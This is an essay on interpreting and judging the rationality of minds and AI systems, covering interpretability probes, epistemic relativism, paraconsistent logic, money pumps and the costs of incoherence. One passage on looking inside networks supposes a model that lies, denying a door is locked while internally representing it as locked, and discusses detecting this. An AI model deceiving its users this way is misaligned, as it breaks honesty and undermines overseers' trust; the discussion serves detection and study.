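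Goldstein and Levinstein split the question of whether language models have minds into two parts. They find strong evidence that the models represent the world, but they think beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, which they look for mainly in the chatbots built on those models. A chatbot's outputs would have to be stable enough that the best explanation for them was that it was pursuing a goal. Behaviour in games suggests that some chatbots plan how to reach a goal, but Goldstein and Levinstein call the evidence inconclusive. An observer can't call a chatbot's reversal between two choices irrational until she knows that it had the same goal in both.

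### Contents that humans lack

The four descriptions of the "strawberry" mistake all assume that "two" means the number two. Cappelen and Dever generally accept such assumptions. They hold that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, because it plainly understands questions and answers them. But they also think an AI system could have alien contents, that is, thoughts or categories that humans lack.

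In one of Cappelen and Dever's examples, people in a community are dying younger for unknown reasons. An AI system searches medical records, weather reports, traffic data and much else, and finds a crucial factor shared by some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor may fit none of our categories. Cappelen and Dever also mention a study in which researchers used GPT-4 to label the neurons of an older model. GPT-4 linked one neuron to truth, skin or sun. They say that this could be an odd combination of human concepts or a sign of a concept we don't have, and that such findings don't prove that alien contents exist.

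Contradictions would be harder to identify in a system whose concepts were unlike ours. Suppose a bank's system labels Lucie "high risk" and also predicts that she will repay every loan. These outputs conflict if "high risk" has the bank's usual meaning, but they may not if the system uses the label for some category of its own.

Davidson would ask how we could recognise a category that we couldn't translate. Cappelen and Dever answer that we might see a system sorting objects intelligently even if none of our categories sorted them the same way. They suggest translating the system's content into the nearest human content, as we do when we report someone's "ouch" as "she is in pain". An approximate translation may be good enough for communication, but it is a poor basis for accusing the system of incoherence, because a small correction to the translation could remove the contradiction.

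### Looking inside

Davidson's interpreter could use only behaviour. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) points out that the philosopher David Lewis gave his interpreter every physical fact about a person, and that researchers can come close to having the equivalent facts about a neural network. He proposes a "thought logger", a system that would list a model's beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they changed. A log from a chess game might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move would win, and then the goal of making that move.

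A log like this would have to identify whole propositions and the network's attitude to each, not just concepts. If "kill" and "humans" are both active in a network, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even the full proposition could be a goal, a prediction or a supposition. In 2024, Feng and colleagues built probes that detect names and countries and match them to recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". Their method handles only the kinds of proposition that researchers have chosen in advance.

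The Othello model provides the best case for looking inside a network. A probe might pick up information that the network contains but does not use to choose moves. Chalmers reports that researchers tested whether the model used such information by changing the internal activity that stood for a black tile on one square to the activity for a white tile. The model then made moves that suited a white tile there. Observing its ordinary moves could not have shown that it used this state to choose them. Millière and Buckner describe a similar result for grammar, in which erasing information about singular and plural from a model's activity made it worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

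Internal evidence could be especially useful where different descriptions predict the same behaviour, as the rational, anti-rational and goalless descriptions of the robot did. It might also reveal a lie, which an observer can't detect using the Minimal Assent Connection. If a model always denied that a door was locked, but the internal state guiding its route through a building represented the door as locked, the observer would have a reason to discount its answers.

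*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that internal methods are too fragile for this work and that interpretation should be grounded in behaviour. Chalmers discusses an experiment that illustrates the problem. Researchers located activity in a model that seemed to store the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and altered the model so that it put the tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when prompted with "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Models can also process "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately, which suggests that some of these methods find words rather than concepts.

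The fragility may come from the model as well as the method. The researchers may have altered only part of a belief, or the model may never have had one general belief about the tower, only separate habits for separate questions. Sheba the chimpanzee posed a similar difficulty when she could use a rule with numerals but not with sweets. In both cases, researchers needed to observe more behaviour to find out how far the supposed belief extended.

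Cappelen and Dever's more basic objection is that when a researcher labels part of a system, something about the system must make the label correct. For example, a researcher might find the image that most strongly activates a neuron, look at it and call the neuron a dog-snout detector. But if thinking about Aristotle always activated an Argentina-shaped pattern in someone's brain, it wouldn't follow that she was thinking about Argentina. Cappelen and Dever also argue that failing to find a reasoning step inside a system doesn't show that it isn't reasoning, because whether a system follows a rule may depend partly on things outside it.

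This is a good argument against reading contents directly from a picture, but it is weaker against the Othello experiment, where changing the state changed the moves as the label predicted. The researchers could check their labels because they knew the board position. To train a probe for a model's goals in the same way, they would need examples in which they already knew those goals.

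## Whether any standard of rationality is neutral

Every check on a rule of reasoning is itself reasoning that follows some rule, so nobody can check such a rule from outside, the way researchers could check a label for a state inside the Othello model against the board. Epistemic relativists conclude that people can justify a set of rules only by using those same rules. If they are right, there is no neutral standard, one that observer and system both have reason to accept whatever their other differences. An observer who called a system irrational would then be telling us only that its rules differed from hers.

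### The relativist's argument

In *Fear of Knowledge* (2006), a book against relativism, the philosopher Paul Boghossian built up the relativist's case before attacking it. Boghossian (2008), in *Replies to Wright, MacFarlane and Sosa*, restates its main premises. With the reasons filled in, the argument goes like this:

1. To justify a system of rules for forming beliefs, its defenders have to reason, and so they have to use some rules.
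2. If they use the system's own rules, their justification is circular. If they borrow rules from another system, those rules need a justification too.
3. Defenders of a rival system can justify it in the same circular way, so a circular justification doesn't favour either system.
4. So nobody can justify one system over another, except relative to a system they already accept.
5. If there were facts about which system is correct, people could form justified beliefs about them.
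6. So there are no such facts.

Without the fifth step, the argument would lead only to scepticism, since one system might be correct even though nobody could show which one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Relativism* gives the relativist's answer, that it is dogmatic and pointless to insist that one standpoint is superior when there is no way to prove it. Boghossian doesn't want to win by denying the fifth step, so he attacks the fourth.

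### Galileo and the cardinal

He tests the argument on a dispute that the American philosopher Richard Rorty had used in its favour. As MacFarlane retells it in *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Bayes*, Galileo's telescope had shown him thousands of unknown stars, the phases of Venus and the moons of Jupiter. Cardinal Bellarmine warned him not to promote Copernicus's theory that the earth moves around the sun. The story that Bellarmine refused to look through the telescope is apocryphal, and the example is better without it, because if he did look, he had the same evidence as Galileo. He accepted that the theory correctly predicted the movements of the heavens, but denied that this was enough to show that it was literally true, given what the Bible says about the sun rising and setting.

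Galileo and Bellarmine both trusted their eyes in good conditions, accepted what plainly followed from their beliefs, and expected regular patterns to continue. Bellarmine also treated the Bible as evidence about the heavens. If asked to justify this, he could have appealed to the Bible's own authority, which Galileo would have called circular. But Galileo couldn't defend his eyesight without relying on his senses, or his trust in regular patterns without pointing out that they had continued so far. Rorty concluded that we share Galileo's standards because Galileo won.

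Boghossian replies that Bellarmine's system was not a real rival. Bellarmine used his eyes to read the Bible, expected its text to be the same the next day, and used logic to work out what it implied. He also trusted his eyes about the sky, as when he saw that the moon was half full. He needed a relevant difference between the sky and nearby things to justify letting scripture overrule his eyesight about one but not the other. Without such a difference, his distinction was arbitrary, which Boghossian counts as a kind of incoherence. So we should suppose that Bellarmine thought there was ordinary evidence that God had revealed the Bible, and that he and Galileo disagreed about this evidence.

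Bellarmine could have answered that the cases differ, because someone who doubts what he sees across a field can walk over and touch it, but nobody in 1615 could visit Venus. This answer probably helps Boghossian, though, because it is an ordinary reason that Galileo could have weighed. Vanrie and Van Dyck (2021), in *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Galileo*, think the real disagreement was about what to do when principles conflict, as they did once there were telescopic observations. In their view, the two men developed different but equally rational procedures for this, and neither could justify his own without circularity.

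MacFarlane reaches a similar conclusion through subjective Bayesianism, the view that people may start with any consistent set of probabilities but must then update them by Bayes' theorem. Suppose Galileo gives Copernicus's theory a probability of 1/2 and Bellarmine, who trusts his reading of scripture, gives it 1/1,000. They agree that a certain observation is 20 times more likely if the theory is true than if it is false. After making the observation, Galileo should put the theory's probability at 20/21, or about 95%. Bellarmine's odds rise from 1:999 to 20:999, so he should put it at about 2%. MacFarlane says that Bellarmine is no less justified, given his starting point, than Galileo is given his.

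This kind of disagreement need not last. After four independent observations of the same strength, Bellarmine should be over 99% sure that Copernicus was right. But if he had initially given Copernicus's view zero probability, no observation could have moved him, and a subjective Bayesian would not fault him. Boghossian objects that subjective Bayesianism lets the craziest beliefs count as justified. He adds that it is not fully relativist, because it applies Bayes' theorem to everybody. He compares it to the rule "When in Rome, do as the Romans do", which applies to everyone but requires different manners in different places. Epstein's liberal monism and Elqayam's grounded rationality have a similar structure.

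MacFarlane also doubts that shared rules settle as much as Boghossian needs. People who generalise from observed cases have to decide how many are enough, which depends on what else they know. In an extreme example from the statistician I. J. Good, a woman knows that she lives in one of two worlds. One has 100 crows, all black, and a million other birds. The other has 1,000 black crows, one white crow and a million other birds. She picks a bird at random, and it is a black crow. The chance of this was about 1 in 10,000 in the first world and about 1 in 1,000 in the second. If she began with even odds, she should now be about 91% sure that *not* all crows are black.

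Boghossian answers that she could have worked this out before she saw any birds, so the example doesn't make the rule itself depend on experience. That seems right, but an observer who shares all her rules and has never heard of the two worlds would still think she was reasoning backwards.

### The charge of self-refutation

Plato made the oldest objection to relativism in response to Protagoras, who held that man is the measure of all things. If everything people believe is true, then those who believe Protagoras is wrong are right. Relativists could exempt their own thesis and call it true from every standpoint, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is hard to see what would justify the exemption. They could instead admit that relativism is true only from some standpoints.

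The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism* points out that the objection affects only relativism about everything. A relativist about justification can hold that it is simply true that all justification is relative. But the relativist presumably also thinks this belief is justified, and a critic can ask whose standards justify it.

In a 1982 paper, the sociologists Barnes and Bloor denied that anyone can separate standards that are really rational from standards that people merely accept locally, and they made no exception for their own. They judge by their own standards, which they prefer, as everybody does, and they argue with people who share enough of them. Both belonged to the Strong Programme in the sociology of science, which looks for the same kinds of cause behind true beliefs and false ones.

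*The Problem of Relativism in the Sociology of (Scientific) Knowledge* (Schantz and Seidel, 2011) summarises a reply by the philosopher Harvey Siegel. He grants that everyone reasons from some perspective, but denies that relativism follows, since people can still get beyond the one they have. A gambler who believes in lucky streaks can learn probability theory and see his old bets differently. Siegel also thinks relativism undermines the programme's claim to be scientific, because other sociologists could explain the same beliefs by different causes. Barnes defends relativism as a scientific attitude and points to the research it has inspired.

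Barnes and Bloor avoid contradicting themselves, but they seem to give their opponents no reason to agree with them. Their one remaining option is to address an opponent who already accepts the premises of the relativist's argument. They can show her what follows from those premises without claiming that the premises are neutral, and she then has to find the faulty step.

Boghossian defines relativism partly by the claim that no system of rules is more correct than any other. Kusch, in *Epistemic Relativism and Pluralism*, discusses whether relativists are committed to this claim. The commitment would be awkward, because declaring all systems equal seems to involve comparing them from outside. Relativists can instead say that anyone who ranks the systems has to use the standards of one of them, which leaves relativists free to rank their own first.

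Boghossian (2007), in *The Case against Epistemic Relativism*, asks what it could mean for a relativist to accept an epistemic system, which seems to consist of principles about which evidence justifies which beliefs. Relativists can't believe that these principles are true, because they deny that evidence justifies anything independently of a system. They could call the principles incomplete, but nobody can accept an incomplete statement such as "Tom is taller than". They could also treat the principles as commands, such as "If you see it clearly, believe it!", but evidence often only permits a belief, while a command would require it.

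Boghossian also objects that relativists change the meaning of "justified". On their account, when Galileo says that his observations justify Copernicus's theory, he means that they justify it according to the system he accepts. Boghossian thinks this only describes the system, which someone can do without endorsing it, just as a vegetarian can correctly report that a recipe requires bacon without thinking that anyone ought to follow it.

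The philosopher Gideon Rosen suggested on the relativist's behalf that people accept such commands because they expect them to lead to true beliefs, and would drop any that didn't. Boghossian replies that in that case a system is better if its commands do lead to true beliefs. This reply is strong because the relativist has distinguished rules of belief from rules of etiquette by giving rules of belief a purpose, and some rules serve that purpose better than others.

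A sociologist who only wants to explain why people believe things loses little by giving up the word "justified". But he then can't tell observers that they *ought* not to apply their own standards to other communities, and that claim is often what attracts people to relativism.

### Carroll's tortoise

The relativist's second step treats a rule that someone uses as if it were something she assumes. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a short dialogue from 1895, shows that these are different. Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept a simple piece of geometry:

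- (A) If two things are each equal to a third, they are equal to one another.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are each equal to a third thing.
- (Z) Those two sides are equal to one another.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but doesn't accept that Z must be true if they are. Achilles asks him to accept this and writes it down as C: if A and B are true, Z is true. The Tortoise accepts C but still doesn't accept Z, so Achilles adds D: if A, B and C are true, Z is true. The Tortoise accepts that too. When the narrator comes back some months later, Achilles has written down more than a thousand steps, and there are millions still to come.

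Each new line describes the inference that the Tortoise ought to make, but at some point he has to make it himself by going from the premises to Z. If people had to state and defend every rule before using it, nobody could infer anything, so the requirement would rule out Bellarmine's reasoning as well as Galileo's.

Boghossian's half of *Blind Reasoning* (Boghossian and Williamson) contains a modern version of the problem. In his example, he believes that if today is the 20th, the pianist Martha Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall. He sees that today is the 20th and concludes that she is playing. Suppose he may draw this conclusion only if he first knows that the inference is valid. He might know that all inferences of this form are valid, and that this one has the form. But to conclude that this one is valid, he has to make another inference of the same form, which is the kind he was trying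 to justify. Boghossian concludes that our most basic reasoning has to be "blind but blameless".

A blind inference can be blameworthy even if it never goes wrong. Someone who learned that *x*, *y*, *z* and *n* were positive whole numbers, with *n* greater than 2, might immediately conclude that *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ doesn't equal *z*ⁿ. She would always be right, because this is Fermat's last theorem. But if she had never heard of the theorem's proof, she would have no right to be so sure.

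### When a circle is harmless

In *Knowledge of Logic*, Boghossian (2001) distinguishes two kinds of circular argument. A grossly circular argument includes its conclusion among its premises, so anything can be proved this way. A rule-circular argument only uses, in at least one step, the rule it is meant to support. His main example is modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*". The argument for the rule starts by supposing that *p* and "if *p* then *q*" are both true. From the meaning of "if", we know that if both are true, *q* is true. We then use modus ponens to conclude that *q* is true.

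A rule-circular argument can fail. If someone's rule was to believe whatever he read in a certain almanac, and the almanac warned readers not to trust it, following the rule would give him a reason to reject it. Passing is therefore some evidence in a rule's favor, but only weak evidence, because bad rules can pass too. A gambler who always expects his luck to turn may admit that this method has nearly always failed, and use the same method to conclude that it is about to work.

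Boghossian discusses a worse example, the invented word "tonk". Its rules let us infer "A tonk B" from A, and B from "A tonk B". So from "it is raining" we could infer "it is raining tonk the moon is made of cheese", and from that, "the moon is made of cheese". Someone who already reasons with these rules can use them to defend the rules themselves.

To exclude such rules, Boghossian proposes that people may use a rule without first defending it if the rule helps give a word its meaning. Someone who never inferred *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*" would not mean "if" by that word. The rules for "tonk" fail this test because no meaning could satisfy them. "A tonk B" would have to be true whenever A is true and false whenever B is false, which is impossible when A is true and B is false.

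*Knowledge of Validity* notes that philosophers who defend such arguments don't offer them to sceptics, and describes the arguments as a way for people to justify their own rules to themselves. Schechter and Enoch (2006), in *Meaning and Justification*, agree that thinkers can't be required to have a non-circular justification for every rule they use. But they think this leaves unexplained why people may rely on some basic rules and not others.

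Boghossian's answer works better for "if" than for the rules that Galileo and Bellarmine disagreed about. He admits that no word seems to get its meaning from our expecting patterns to continue, so two people could share all their concepts and still draw different lessons from experience. The philosopher Ernest Sosa imagined a stubborn Bellarmine who has no doubts about revelation, and asked whether he would be any less entitled to his system than we are to ours. Boghossian accepts that people could be justified in believing bad rules, and says circularity is the hardest problem in his book.

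He gives a good reason to think Galileo could rely on his own rules without defending them first, but he doesn't show that Bellarmine couldn't do the same. To settle a dispute like theirs, an observer needs a standard that both sides already have reason to accept.

### A minimal logic

Logic is an obvious candidate for a neutral standard, because even people who want to revise it seem to need some. Quine thought we could choose a logic as we choose a scientific theory, by pairing each theory with a logic and keeping the pair that best predicts what we observe. Boghossian points out that people would need some logic to compare the pairs. They would have to infer that a pair is best because it made the best predictions, and they couldn't record the same prediction as both failing and not failing. He adds that they wouldn't need all of classical logic, so they might be able to settle some disputes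 about logic this way.

The law of non-contradiction, that no statement is both true and false, looks like a rule that everybody needs. But some logicians reject it. One motive is that in classical logic a single contradiction implies everything. Suppose one page of a land register records that Smith owns a field and another page records that he doesn't:

1. Smith owns the field.
2. So either Smith owns the field or the moon is made of cheese.
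3. Smith doesn't own the field.
4. So the moon is made of cheese.

No sensible clerk would reason like this. Logics that block the argument are called paraconsistent. In one devised by the philosopher Graham Priest, a statement can be true, false or both. If "Smith owns the field" is both, then line 2 is true because its first half is true, and so is line 3, but line 4 is only false. Priest's logic therefore doesn't allow the step from lines 2 and 3 to line 4. Many people use such logics only as a safe way to handle conflicting records, but Priest thinks some contradictions are true. His favourite example is "This sentence is false."

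So an observer can't treat non-contradiction as neutral just because most people accept it. In 1978, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested a weaker rule, that *not every* statement is both true and false, which has a better chance of being neutral. Priest accepts this too. A register with "yes" recorded for every question would be useless to its readers, and listeners couldn't tell what a person thought if she agreed to everything. Inference would also be pointless for her, because she would already accept every conclusion. Relativists also seem to need some limit of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Max Kölbel, who defends a form of relativism, makes an exception for claims such as "this object is both beautiful and not beautiful".

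Putnam's rule may well be neutral, but observers will rarely be able to use it to judge a system irrational. Bellarmine and the Azande both obeyed it. If a system broke it by accepting everything, we would probably say that the system wasn't making assertions at all, which would make it arational rather than irrational.

A slightly stronger rule would be more useful. Priest distinguishes rejecting a statement from accepting that it is false, and says that nobody can accept and reject the same statement at the same time. The clerk may be able to accept a register that contradicts itself, but she can't both approve and refuse Smith's sale of the field. This rule applies to anything that has to act on what it accepts, though it doesn't determine whether the clerk should approve the sale.

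### Paying to go round in a circle

An observer who wants to criticise someone's preferences can look for a loss that the person would recognise, like that of the coffee drinker who kept paying to swap drinks. To put numbers on it, suppose a woman prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will always pay $1 to swap what she has for something she prefers. She starts with A and $10, and meets a trader who has B and C:

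| Trade | What she holds afterwards | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | A | $10 |
| Pays $1 to swap A for C | C | $9 |
| Pays $1 to swap C for B | B | $8 |
| Pays $1 to swap B for A | A | $7 |

She has A again but is $3 poorer, and the trader can start over. Philosophers call this a money pump. The critic doesn't have to say which option she ought to want, because she wants money and has lost some and got nothing in return.

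She loses the money only if she doesn't look ahead. Suppose she knows that the trader will make these three offers in order and leave as soon as she refuses one. If she reaches the last offer, she will take it and finish with A and $7. So when she holds C and $9, she is choosing between keeping them and ending up with A and $7. She prefers C to A and would rather have more money, so she refuses. She can therefore safely make the first trade, paying $1 for C, and stop there. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz has designed a pump that works on people who look ahead, but his trader has to keep coming back after they refuse.

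Many systems never meet a trader, but some of them could still lose in the same way. A bird with circular preferences among three perches would fly from one to the next until exhausted, as long as all three stayed within reach. But if it only came across two at a time, and rarely the same two, its preferences might never harm it. The bird that tried the hedge, orchard and field in winter had circular first choices because they gave it the best chance of surviving.

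Defenders of the money pump often say that the trader only exposes an existing fault. If the woman could have any one of A, B and C for free, whichever she took, there would be another she preferred. Her preferences would fail to guide her even though nobody was cheating her. This is a better argument than the one about money, but it applies only to a system that has to choose among all three. The rule against circular preferences is therefore conditional. A system has reason to accept it if it has something to lose and is likely to face the choices that would cause the loss.

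### How much incoherence costs

Whether people do face such choices is a question for research. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, searched for studies showing that people pay a price for breaking rules of coherence:

| Rule | What they searched | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 107 articles | No case of anyone becoming a money pump |
| Ranking options the same way whichever method is used to ask | 1,036 articles | Four studies that tested for a cost |
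| Choosing the same way however the options are worded | Hundreds of studies of framing | A few negotiation studies with indirect signs of a cost |
| Independence from irrelevant alternatives | 200 publications | No demonstration of a cost |

Arkes and colleagues also wrote to a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers on judgement and decision making. Respondents named ten studies, but Arkes and colleagues thought only one was worth a closer look. In that study, people placed imaginary bets that broke the rule that "A and B" can't be more probable than A. An earlier experiment had found the same with real payments.

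The four studies in the table's second row are about preference reversals. In a well-known pair of bets, one gives 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and one chance of losing $1. The other gives 11 chances in 36 of winning $16 and 25 chances of losing $1.50. Their average payoffs are almost the same, $3.86 and $3.85. Many people would rather play the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Suppose someone prices the safer bet at $3 and the riskier one at $5. A trader can sell her the riskier bet for $5, swap it for the safer one, which she would rather play, and buy that back for $3, leaving her with no bet and $2 less than she started with.

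When experimenters exploited people in this way, most soon learned. In one study, reversals fell from 33% to below 5% after nine rounds. In another, all but two of 54 people stopped reversing their preferences after three rounds. In a third, people reversed their preferences as often as before, but each reversal cost them 39% less on average. But in an experiment with real money and no trader, reversals were as common after six rounds as at the start.

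These results suggest that people treat exploitation as a reason to change when they meet it, but can go on being incoherent when nobody exploits them. Arkes and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence that incoherence is harmful doesn't show that it is harmless. Researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test, or looked for it, found nothing and been unable to publish. People in a laboratory also see their losses at once, whereas both shoppers and psychologists might miss small losses from inconsistent choices made in different shops over several years.

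Arkes and colleagues make a stronger case that coherent people aren't especially likely to be right. In one study, 125 academics, nearly all economists, estimated probabilities about prostate cancer screening. How well a person's estimates fitted together under Bayes' theorem did not correlate with how accurate they were, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. In another study, of more than 800 people, those whose preferences were inconsistent over time earned more on average than those with consistent preferences. This result comes from only one set of laboratory choices, but it contradicts what most researchers would have predicted.

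Arkes and colleagues also compare two sets of beliefs about whether HIV causes AIDS. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that it does and a 99% chance that it doesn't is coherent. They cite an estimate that similar beliefs in the South African government led to about 330,000 deaths by delaying treatment. Someone who instead puts the chances at 99.9% and 1% is incoherent, because they add up to 100.9%, but would have made the right decision.

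Joyce's argument about accuracy, which Hofweber and colleagues applied to language models, is compatible with this. HIV does cause AIDS, so the first person's Brier score is 0.99² + 0.99², or about 1.96, and the second person's is 0.001² + 0.01², or about 0.0001. Lower scores are better, so the second person is much more accurate despite being incoherent. She could improve her score slightly, whether or not HIV caused AIDS, by changing her figures to 99.45% and 0.55%. Joyce proved that some coherent set of beliefs would be more accurate than hers, but most coherent sets would be much less accurate. An observer can therefore recommend coherence to anyone who wants accurate beliefs, as long as the observer doesn't take coherence as a sign that a person's beliefs are already accurate.

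### Who decides what counts as success

If coherence is a poor guide to how well people do, an observer might judge them by their outcomes instead. Arkes and colleagues mention measures such as health, wealth, accuracy and marital happiness, and ultimately survival and reproduction. Berg and Gigerenzer similarly ask whether behaviour fits the demands of the environment well enough for an organism to reach its goals. But these measures can conflict, as when a monk is poor and childless but content, and they don't determine which of them should count.

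A person's role can also change what counts as success. In a variation on Wason's four-card task, Gerd Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug told people that anyone who works at the weekend gets a day off during the week. Each card gave information about one employee, and people chose which cards to turn over to see whether anyone had broken the rule. Some took the part of an employee and others the part of the employer, and each group looked for people who might be cheating them. Of the "employees", 75% chose "worked at the weekend" and "did not get a day off", which is also the logical answer. Most of the "employers" chose "did not work at the weekend" and "did get a day off", a pair that only 2% of the "employees" chose.

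The "employers" may also have read the rule as meaning that people get a day off *only* if they work at the weekend, which would make their choice logical too. Either way, an observer who assumed one right answer without asking what each group was trying to find out would have judged one group unfairly.

Prediction is a better candidate for a neutral measure of success in forming beliefs. Plato used it against Protagoras. If two people make incompatible predictions, events will show both of them that at least one was wrong. But Bellarmine agreed with Galileo that Copernicus's theory made good predictions, and still denied that it was true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how arguments for science over religion assume that solving theoretical puzzles and controlling one's surroundings are good. Someone who values tradition and faith more than prediction can accept all of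 science's predictive results and still not be convinced that it is better than religion.

Past success alone also doesn't establish which rules to follow next. A gambler who always expects his luck to turn may agree that he has lost far more than his neighbour, who bets on what has usually happened. They use the same measure and the same record. To persuade the gambler that he will go on losing, the neighbour has to assume that the pattern will continue, and the gambler rejects that assumption. We needn't take his objection very seriously, but we can't answer it with more results.

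An observer might try to avoid these disputes by asking only whether a system keeps itself going, as Maturana's idea of a cognitive domain suggests. The observer can tell whether a bacterium has survived without considering its values, but still has to decide what must survive and for how long. Berg and Gigerenzer mention cases where a family does best if some members act against their own interests, because this spreads the risk. They also report that when the environment itself can change, simple rules that look inferior on average may outperform rules that maximise the expected number of offspring.

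Suppose good and bad years are equally likely for a plant. A seed that sprouts in a good year leaves four seeds, and one that sprouts in a bad year dies and leaves none. Seeds that stay in the ground always survive. In one kind of plant every seed sprouts each year, and in another only half do:

| After ten years | Every seed sprouts | Half the seeds sprout |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of seeds for each one at the start | 1,024 | About 58 |
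| Number for each one at the start, if five years were good and five bad | 0 | About 3 |
| Chance that any are left, starting with 1,024 seeds | 1 in 1,024 | Certain |

Plants whose seeds all sprout each year do far better on average than plants that keep some seeds dormant, but only because their numbers multiply about a million times in the rare decade with no bad years. The plants that keep some seeds dormant are almost certain to be the ones that survive. A seed that stays dormant in a good year does worse than one that sprouts, but the family survives because some seeds stay dormant. So an observer could call the same dormant seed a success or a failure, depending on whether she was counting seeds, families or average numbers of descendants.

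Persistence is also a strange standard for rationality. Granite lasts longer than anything alive, but it doesn't reason. A system with goals may care about something more than its own survival, as parents often do about their children. Other systems have no reason to continue once they have achieved their purpose. For example, workers may form a committee to win a strike and dissolve it after they win. Anyone who judged the committee by its persistence would have to call it a failure, even though it did what the workers formed it to do.
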